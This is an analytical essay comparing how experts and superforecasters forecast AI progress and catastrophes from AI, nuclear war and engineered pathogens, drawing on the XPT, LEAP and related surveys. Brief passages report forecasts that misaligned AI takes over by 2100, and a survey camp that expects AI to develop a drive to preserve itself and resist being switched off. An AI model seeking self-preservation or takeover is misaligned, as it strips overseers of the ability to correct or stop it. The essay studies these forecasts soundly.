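Some AI results in mathematics need much less human guidance than others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison from *Quanta Magazine*, which reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

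In August and September 2025, LEAP had asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others doubted that current kinds of AI could come up with the new ideas a solution would need.

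Claude's help probably counts as substantial. LEAP's question requires a contribution that people probably couldn't have produced without AI, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the question may not resolve for some time. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. If the answer depends on the prize, the question could resolve in late 2028 at the earliest, and only if releasing code without a readable paper counts as publication.

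The proof came earlier than LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected. The two groups had given similar probabilities, so it is no reason to trust one over the other. It does favour the quarter of experts who had given at least 50% for 2030 over the quarter who had given 10% or less.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the two groups largely agreed about AI progress in general, with superforecasters expecting slightly less of it. Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes of 2022. But LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, so they may also have been more cautious than the AI experts in the XPT.

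### How far should the AI results shift trust?

Each ratio in the table of AI results measures how strongly that result favours the experts. If someone initially thought the two groups were equally likely to be right about AI, the MATH result alone should lead them to favour the experts by 2.3 to one. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to one, or more than 98% confidence in the experts.

Multiplying each group's forecasts gives the chance of all four results happening only if the results were independent, meaning that knowing one would not have helped anyone predict the next. On that assumption, the chance was about 1 in 500 based on the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters'. Hardly anyone in either group would have accepted those figures, because all four results depend on how fast AI improves.

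Suppose the experts had thought fast progress 25% likely and the superforecasters 10%. Suppose also that each of the four results had a 90% chance if progress was fast and a 2% chance if it was slow. The experts would then give each result 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 2% = 24%, and the superforecasters would give it 10.8%. Both figures are close to the real averages.

The experts gave the first result 2.2 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Once that result is in, both groups can see that progress is probably fast. The experts would then give the second result 85% and the superforecasters 75%, a ratio of only 1.1, and the last two results would add almost nothing. All four together favour the experts by 2.5 to one, whereas multiplying the original ratios would have given 24 to one. More benchmarks would not raise the combined ratio, because the experts had originally thought fast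 progress only 2.5 times as likely as the superforecasters had.

These inputs are made up, but the strength of evidence they imply seems about reasonable. Evidence that strong would raise someone's confidence in the experts from 50% to 71%. Someone who began 90% sure of the superforecasters would still be 78% sure of them.

All of this concerns how capable AI becomes, and a person can expect very capable AI without expecting it to kill everyone. The XPT's follow-up survey suggests that even if the benchmarks completely convinced a typical superforecaster that human-level AI would exist by 2070, that person would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at half of what experts gave without that assumption.

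The survey also asked participants to assume that by 2070 the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Hadshar reports that, under this assumption, experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 1%. With the deadline for extinction moved to 2200, the figures were 5% and 3%. The groups were closer when they assumed both rapid progress and plenty of time for it to go wrong, but benchmark scores can't show which group is right about the remaining risk.

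### Accuracy was unrelated to worry about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A consistent difference would have been a reason to move towards the view of the most accurate participants.

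This makes a strong link unlikely, but there could be a weak one. With 169 participants and no real link, chance would produce correlations between -0.15 and 0.15 about 95% of the time. A true correlation of 0.15 would mean that accuracy explained only about 2% of the variation in risk estimates. Scores from 38 questions are also noisy, which makes any real link look weaker than it is. Opposite patterns could also cancel out in the overall score, because people who expected fast technological change would have scored better on AI questions and worse on climate questions.

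The lack of a link is less surprising given that the participants most and least worried about AI had made similar short-run forecasts, so their scores would be similar even though their views about 2100 differed.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey of people who were more worried about AI. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop over the coming year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

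Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, they expected the best score to be 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 40.7%. They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which it did. But they greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

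People who are very worried about AI can forecast its abilities well a year ahead. Within this group, though, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The survey had no separate group of superforecasters for comparison.

### Do superforecasters beat experts?

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021) used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify good forecasters. They describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, as does the research on superforecasters. They also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

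That is a good reason to prefer superforecasters to ordinary volunteers, but it doesn't show that they beat experts. In the comparison people usually cite for that claim, the Good Judgment Project used its own algorithm to combine the amateurs' forecasts, while the experts traded in a prediction market with little activity. When both sides used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

In the XPT, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. So if researchers combine one side's forecasts well and the other's badly, they could find a large difference between two equally skilled groups.

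*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarizes past research showing that experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields, and that people who forecast one subject very well may not do so in another. This gives reason to doubt both groups. The XPT results are consistent with it. On questions about technology and security up to three years ahead, superforecasters had no detectable advantage over experts. But they matched specialists in several fields at once, which is impressive because most of them had no special training in those fields.

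### Are good reciprocal scorers more reliable?

Among both experts and superforecasters, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their "reciprocal scores", tended to give lower estimates of risk. For example, Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. Hadshar thinks it plausible that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy in general, in which case these lower estimates would deserve more weight. There is evidence that the scores correlate with short-run accuracy, but nobody knows whether they correlate with long-run accuracy.

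The results from the 38 questions weaken this argument. If good reciprocal scorers gave low estimates because they were better forecasters, we would expect people who did well on those questions to have given low estimates too, and they didn't. This isn't conclusive, because reciprocal scores could be weakly related to both accuracy and low estimates even if accuracy and low estimates are unrelated.

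The scoring may also favour people with low estimates. Suppose Ivan thinks extinction from AI by 2100 is 10% likely, Jo thinks it is impossible, and each assumes that everyone else shares their view. The actual median estimates were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. If the organisers measure squared errors in percentage points, Ivan's squared errors are 92.5 and 49, and Jo's are 0.14 and 9. Jo scores much better, although both have only repeated their own opinions. If most people in the tournament had thought the risk was 10%, Ivan would have scored better.

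The participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts, which probably explains at least part of the pattern. Researchers could check this by comparing participants whose own estimates were similar, to see whether those who better predicted other people's forecasts also did better on the resolved questions.

### What the 2030 questions can decide

Neither group has a track record of forecasting decades ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending track-record methods to long-range questions as an open problem. Hadshar acknowledges limited evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are and on whether experts or superforecasters would be better at them.

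The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the tournament, and should help researchers measure how quickly accuracy fades. In the 2022 model by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, one number, d, sets how fast it fades. If d is 0.9, forecasters keep 89% of their three-year accuracy at eight years, and if d is 0.75, they keep 73%. By 2100, the same values leave 39% and 8% of their original accuracy. A good estimate of d would be useful, but researchers would have to assume that the curve kept its shape for another 70 years.

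The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction. This is a better test than the 2025 one because it uses longer-range forecasts, but it will involve the same participants, so a weak link between accuracy and views on extinction will still be hard to detect.

Some questions could strongly favour one group, but only if they turn out a particular way. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). Other questions concern US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work, and the size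 of the software industry. These also depend partly on the pace of AI progress, so their results aren't independent and we can't simply multiply their ratios.

The forecasts of disaster are even more lopsided. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. A catastrophe would shift the odds of which group is right towards the experts by a factor of 35. If none happens, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003. It would take about 200 independent results like that to double the odds in their favour.

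## Does the gap appear with other forecasters, other experts and other risks?

The XPT's medians come from 169 people, and many of its experts belonged to communities that already took extinction seriously. If the gap came from who was recruited, it should shrink when researchers recruit differently or ask about other dangers. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked several new panels similar questions, and other researchers have run their own surveys of forecasters and AI experts.

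### AI catastrophe, as experts saw it in 2026

In LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. They also estimated it under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for the two scenarios, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians without a scenario.

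| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the XPT, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The 5% figure from LEAP's experts is about 2.4 times smaller than the first and 2.3 times larger than the second, so in ratio terms it is almost exactly halfway between them.

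LEAP's panel is a different and broader group, so this doesn't mean that AI experts have become less worried since 2022. If 60 members of a panel of 100 think the risk is 12% and the other 40 think it is 2%, the median is 12%. If the panel instead had 40 of the worried people and 60 of the unworried ones, the median would be 2%, without anyone changing their mind.

The superforecasters would be easier to compare, because most of those on LEAP's panel earned the title in the same early tournaments as those in the XPT. But both of the institute's articles give only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe, so they don't show whether the gap has closed.

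The institute does give both groups' figures for a much smaller disaster. Panelists estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to start with a cyberattack or with errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters are evidently willing to give high probabilities to serious harm from AI, but in 2022 they thought it less likely than experts did that the harm would reach hundreds of millions of people.

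### Superforecasters no longer expect AI later

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they change their minds. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. LEAP asked the question again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys.

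| Average forecast for 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Difference | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts almost twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved. The most likely cause is that both groups watched AI improve, since the panelists, unlike the XPT's participants, weren't trying to persuade each other. But most individuals changed their forecasts little. 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

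On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts. METR, the organisation behind the best shared crux of the 2023 debate, also measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, defined as the time they take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If the panelists did agree, the median superforecaster expected this to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

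Both groups may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. Their median forecasts for the longest tasks AI would manage at the 80% standard by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours. METR had already reported three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

People can agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about how risky it is. In the XPT's follow-up survey, experts who assumed human-level AI by 2070 still gave extinction six times the probability that superforecasters did. If superforecasters have changed their minds only about timing, most of the gap, measured as a ratio, should remain. Superforecasters are also more optimistic about AI in general. In the spring 2026 survey, 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

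### Worried forecasters and unworried experts

Some people with excellent forecasting records are very worried about AI. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose founders had competed together on a public forecasting platform and later recruited others with strong records. In 2022, 13 of its forecasters put the chance that AI with the wrong goals would take over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happened before AI became that advanced. This is almost twelve times the XPT superforecasters' median estimate for an AI catastrophe.

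The two questions differ, since an AI could take over without killing 10% of humanity. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* accepts that this makes the forecasts hard to compare, but argues that the wording alone can't explain such a large gap between them. The commenter adds that the XPT had many more superforecasters and paid them for predicting other people's forecasts, but guesses that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology.

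Most of the Samotsvety forecasters had read at least one long report on how AI might seek power, so their high figure could support the idea that superforecasters would worry more if they knew the arguments better. But the group had recruited some members through friends, and by its own account it leaned more towards effective altruism than it otherwise would have. It may therefore have attracted forecasters who were already worried. Its members also disagreed with each other, putting the chance of artificial general intelligence within 20 years at anywhere from 10% to 70%. Samotsvety's estimate still shows that people with good forecasting records can consider the risk high.

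Experts on AI are just as divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 people. Severin Field had emailed 1,090, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference. Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to cluster into two views. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and thought the dangers were overstated and that we could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The average answers below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

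| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

An organiser could therefore get a worried or an unworried panel of "AI experts" by choosing how many safety researchers to invite. Safety researchers made up only 9% of Field's respondents, about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The survey's response rate was 10%, so the other groups may not represent their fields well either.

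The two camps also overlap more than one would expect from their labels. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Because these add up to 120%, at least one respondent in five must have agreed with both. Many experts seem to hold a middle position, that the risks deserve concern but are overstated.

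Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which about 40% of machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. More than half of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that high. The surveys described the bad outcome differently, but the comparison suggests that the XPT's experts were somewhat more worried than their profession as a whole.

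### Nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a later study of nuclear risk, is the best test of whether the XPT's recruitment created the gap. Experts needed at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree. The researchers searched the staff pages of relevant organisations, emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. 110 experts took part, compared with about 13 in the XPT.

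The participants estimated the chance that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median was five times the superforecasters', compared with only twice as high for a nuclear catastrophe in the XPT. Mainstream nuclear policy experts thus disagreed with superforecasters at least as much as the XPT's experts had, which is strong evidence that the gap does not depend on recruiting people who worry about extinction.

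People who study a danger may still exaggerate it. Williams and colleagues tested a version of this by asking experts which conflict would be the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe. Experts who had chosen to answer questions on the Korean Peninsula assigned it 28% of the risk, while other experts assigned it 20%. The researchers found no statistically significant difference for China and the United States, Russia and NATO, or India and Pakistan. These results only weakly support the idea, and they show how experts divide up the risk rather than how large they think it is.

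The public's median was higher still, so superforecasters are the unusual group on nuclear war, and expertise can't explain why some estimates are high and others low. Williams and colleagues describe an older survey that supports this. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2047 at 29%, and 23 people without specialist training put it at 30%.

The superforecasters' low figure doesn't seem to come from different views about nuclear weapons. Participants chose between statements on four disputed subjects, including whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference, although with 41 superforecasters the study could easily have missed a modest one.

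The participants' forecasts for 2030 give a better clue.

| Event before 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills over 500 people in a year | 5% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| A state deliberately uses a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| A state launches in the mistaken belief that it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
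| A nuclear weapon goes off by accident | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |

The groups nearly agreed about events that both thought fairly likely, and disagreed most about accidents and mistaken launches. The experts' medians for the last three rows are all close to 1%. Their median was also 1% for a terrorist group or other non-state actor acquiring nuclear weapons, and for a state other than Iran acquiring them. The superforecasters' medians for the same five events ranged from 0.05% to 5%. The experts may have thought these events about equally likely, but many may have used 1% to mean "very unlikely", whereas superforecasters are used to distinguishing between small probabilities. If so, part of the gap on rare disasters comes from how people use numbers rather than from what they believe.

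This explanation doesn't show that the superforecasters are right, and their figures aren't very consistent across the two studies. Williams and colleagues converted the XPT's forecasts for 2050 into constant yearly risks of 0.12% for experts and 0.063% for superforecasters. Over the 21 years to 2045, these amount to about 2.5% and 1.3%. Those forecasts were for the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. The chance of a war that kills 10 million must be higher, since every war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. The experts' 2024 forecast of 5% is higher than 2.5%, but the superforecasters' forecast of 1% is lower than 1.3%.

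The world didn't obviously become safer between 2022 and 2024. The 2024 superforecasters may have been a less worried group, or they may have approached the question differently in a survey than in a tournament. Either way, superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of a rare disaster can change considerably between studies.

### Epidemics

The XPT's comparison on disease was its weakest, because only seven biorisk experts answered the final questions. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical knowledge.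 The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar but doesn't give their median.

Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that standard until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A typical expert or superforecaster who followed their own conditional forecast would then have had to multiply their estimate by about five. On this risk, the two groups agreed about the danger, and both were wrong about how soon it would grow.

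This agreement contrasts with the XPT, in which the experts' median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters'. But an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe by the XPT's definition, and the XPT's two groups also gave similar forecasts for deadly laboratory leaks. In the results for disease, nuclear war and AI, superforecasters and experts tend to agree about moderate disasters and disagree about the worst ones.

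In another survey, forecasts of a large outbreak came closer together. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an experiment then under way. A non-profit had randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or both the internet and AI chatbots. Only 5.2% of those with chatbots completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% for the chatbot group, and the median virologist had predicted 40%.

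Superforecasters came closest, though the difference between them and the two expert groups combined was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). This result is slight evidence in favor of superforecasters on a question in the experts' own field. The virologists' large error suggests that people who find a task easy may misjudge how hard it is for beginners.

Before seeing the results, the 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results and each other's forecasts. The median fell to 0.2%, and that range became much narrower. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 kept it.

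Participants in the XPT also saw each other's forecasts, but their estimates barely moved. The experiment may explain why the range narrowed in Parry and colleagues' study, because it gave everyone the same new fact about something they had disagreed on. Parry and colleagues can't separate the effect of the experiment from the effect of seeing other people's forecasts, since the forecasters received both at once. People moving towards the crowd also narrows the range, whether or not the crowd is right.

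### Forecasts from language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. It updates its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), weekly. Four leading language models each search the web, read sources and submit a probability with a short rationale, and the dashboard shows the median probability. At launch, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

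The models' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is about two and a half times that of LEAP's experts and nearly the same as the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. Forecasts also varied between models. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, a fivefold difference, as large as the one between experts and superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear study.

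AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the institute announced that a model had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity means the test could not statistically distinguish AI systems from skilled human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest on the platform Metaculus.

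*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further and reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. But Alexander is mostly describing specialised systems that start-ups have built for forecasting, whereas AIRO uses general models. In November he put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. The institute wrote in September that the best models "approach" superforecasters' accuracy, though the same article cites its announcement of parity. The dispute over short-run questions is therefore now only about which systems to count and a timing difference of months.

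For forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, a more important uncertainty is how well this skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question. Alexander thinks researchers still need to find this out. His example is conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody can yet score AIRO's models or people on events in 2100.

The models' agreement with the XPT's AI experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. All four models come from two companies, so they may share the same errors. The XPT's figures are on the web, and the models were trained on human writing and can look things up. A model could therefore give an estimate near 12% by relying on published ones, without assessing the risk independently.

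Still, the models' forecasts count against one argument for the low estimates, that anyone accurate enough on short-run questions would arrive at them. Models about as accurate as superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe almost six times the probability that superforecasters gave it in 2022. But the models had four more years of news about AI to draw on, and superforecasters with the same news might give a higher figure today.

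## Do the two groups put the risks in the same order?

Someone choosing between work on AI and work on nuclear war may not need exact probabilities. If both groups thought AI was five times as dangerous as nuclear war, that comparison would not depend on which group was right about the level of risk. Each group's medians for 2100 rank the four causes that both groups estimated as follows, with the most likely at the top.

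| Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | AI | Nuclear war |
| Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | Nuclear war | AI |
| Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
| Natural pathogens | Natural pathogens | Natural pathogens | Engineered pathogens |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but they disagreed about the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Experts put AI at 12% and nuclear war at 8%, while superforecasters put nuclear war at 4% and AI at 2.13%. Both groups thought a catastrophe from asteroids, volcanoes or other non-human causes was much less likely. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.05%, and a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), gives 0.09% for experts.

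The order also depends on how the organisers divided the risks into categories. Hadshar adds the superforecasters' medians for the two kinds of pathogen to get 1.8% for a biological catastrophe, just below their figure for AI. If the organisers had split AI into accidents and deliberate misuse, each category might have ranked below natural pathogens.

### AI against nuclear war

The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is 5.1 times as high for AI as for nuclear war (0.38% against 0.074%). The experts' is 5.5 times as high (3% against 0.55%). These ratios are close even though the experts' estimates are seven to eight times the superforecasters', but they are this close only for extinction by 2100. The table below divides each group's median for AI by its median for nuclear war, so a figure below 1 means the group thought nuclear war was more likely.

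| By the end of | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 9.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2100 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.53 |

In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to wipe out humanity by 2030, while experts thought the two were equally likely. Superforecasters expected dangerous AI to arrive later than experts did, so a near deadline lowers their estimate of AI risk relative to nuclear risk more than it lowers the experts'.

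Hadshar writes that superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly ten times the risk from nuclear war, both by 2050 and by 2100, and that Ord agrees with them on such ratios. But the superforecasters' median estimates give a ratio of three for 2050 and five for 2100, while Ord's own figures give a hundred. All three comparisons rank AI above nuclear war, but by very different margins.

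The groups differ much more on how AI compares with engineered pathogens. Based on the superforecasters' median forecasts, AI is 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction by 2100, compared with three times as likely based on the experts' medians.

That difference seems to have appeared during the tournament. At its start, the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk were 0.5% for AI and roughly 0.1% for engineered pathogens, a ratio of about five. The experts' medians were 6% and slightly below 1%, a ratio of a little over six. A few months later the ratio was 38 for superforecasters and three for experts, mostly because the superforecasters had sharply cut their pathogen estimate.

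### When a ratio survives a disagreement about levels

Suppose the experts' estimate for each risk is the superforecasters' estimate multiplied by some number k. Then

experts' AI ÷ experts' nuclear = (k for AI ÷ k for nuclear) × (superforecasters' AI ÷ superforecasters' nuclear)

The two groups agree on the ratio between two risks only if k is the same for both, because k then cancels, however large it is. These are the values of k for 2100.

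| Cause | k for extinction | k for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear war | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 3.8 |
| Natural pathogens | 5.6 | 0.85 |

The experts' estimate divided by the superforecasters' estimate is k. The two groups put a pair of risks in opposite orders only when k is larger for the risk superforecasters think is less likely, and by a greater factor than the ratio between the superforecasters' estimates. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 1.9 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, but k is 2.8 times as large for AI as for nuclear war, so experts thought the AI catastrophe was more likely. For extinction, superforecasters thought AI was 38 times as likely a cause as engineered pathogens. Although k is about 13 times as large for engineered pathogens as for AI, that isn't enough to reverse the order, so AI stays first for both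 groups.

k also depends on how bad the outcome is. It was close to 1 for the Forecasting Research Institute's question about a human-caused epidemic in 2028, compared with 100 for extinction from engineered pathogens.

The values for AI (7.9) and nuclear war (7.4) are nearly equal, but there is no obvious reason they had to be. The AI value comes mostly from disagreement about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, while the nuclear value comes mostly from disagreement about whether anyone would survive one.

 

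A match of this kind could easily disappear. Suppose research on nuclear winter persuaded the experts to accept the superforecasters' implied estimate that a nuclear catastrophe has a 1.85% chance of leading to extinction (0.074% divided by 4%). The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war would fall to about 0.15% (8% × 1.85%). Even if nobody had learned anything about AI, the experts' estimates would then make AI 20 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while the superforecasters' estimates would still make it only five times as likely.

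### People who worry about one risk tend to worry about the others

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' estimates were highly correlated across risks. A general belief that the world is fragile could explain this, since it would raise every estimate. But the correlation doesn't establish a common k, because estimates can rise together without rising in proportion, as in this invented example.

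| | Nuclear war | AI | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Nils | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 |
| Olga | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2 |

Ranking the three people by their nuclear estimates gives the same order as ranking them by their AI estimates. Each doubling of the nuclear estimate goes with a quadrupling of the AI estimate, so the correlation is perfect on a logarithmic scale. Yet Mara thinks nuclear war is the greater risk, while Olga thinks AI is.

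A better test is whether the forecasts are equally spread out on each risk, as they would be if a single factor scaled all of a person's estimates. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a reanalysis of the tournament's data, pools about 160 forecasts for each risk from superforecasters and experts of every kind. Its yearly risks correspond to the following chances of extinction from 2023 to 2100.

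| Position among the forecasts | AI | Nuclear war | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00009% | 0.0007% | 0.13 |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4.0% | 9 |

A common factor fits the upper half of the forecasts well, since AI forecasts rise 37-fold from the median to the 95th percentile and nuclear forecasts rise 40-fold. It fits the lower half badly. From the median down to the 5th percentile, AI forecasts fall by a factor of more than 10,000, and nuclear forecasts by a factor of about 140. Moderately and very worried people may therefore differ mainly in their general level of worry, while the least worried dismiss AI far more firmly than they dismiss nuclear war.

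The 5th percentiles depend, though, on the reanalysis leaving out forecasts of exactly zero. Seven people gave zero for AI and ten gave zero for nuclear war, most of them superforecasters. Ten is more than 5% of the nuclear forecasts, so if the zeros were included, the 5th percentile for nuclear war would be zero and no longer above the one for AI. Also, the people at a given percentile for AI may not be the same people as those at that percentile for nuclear war.

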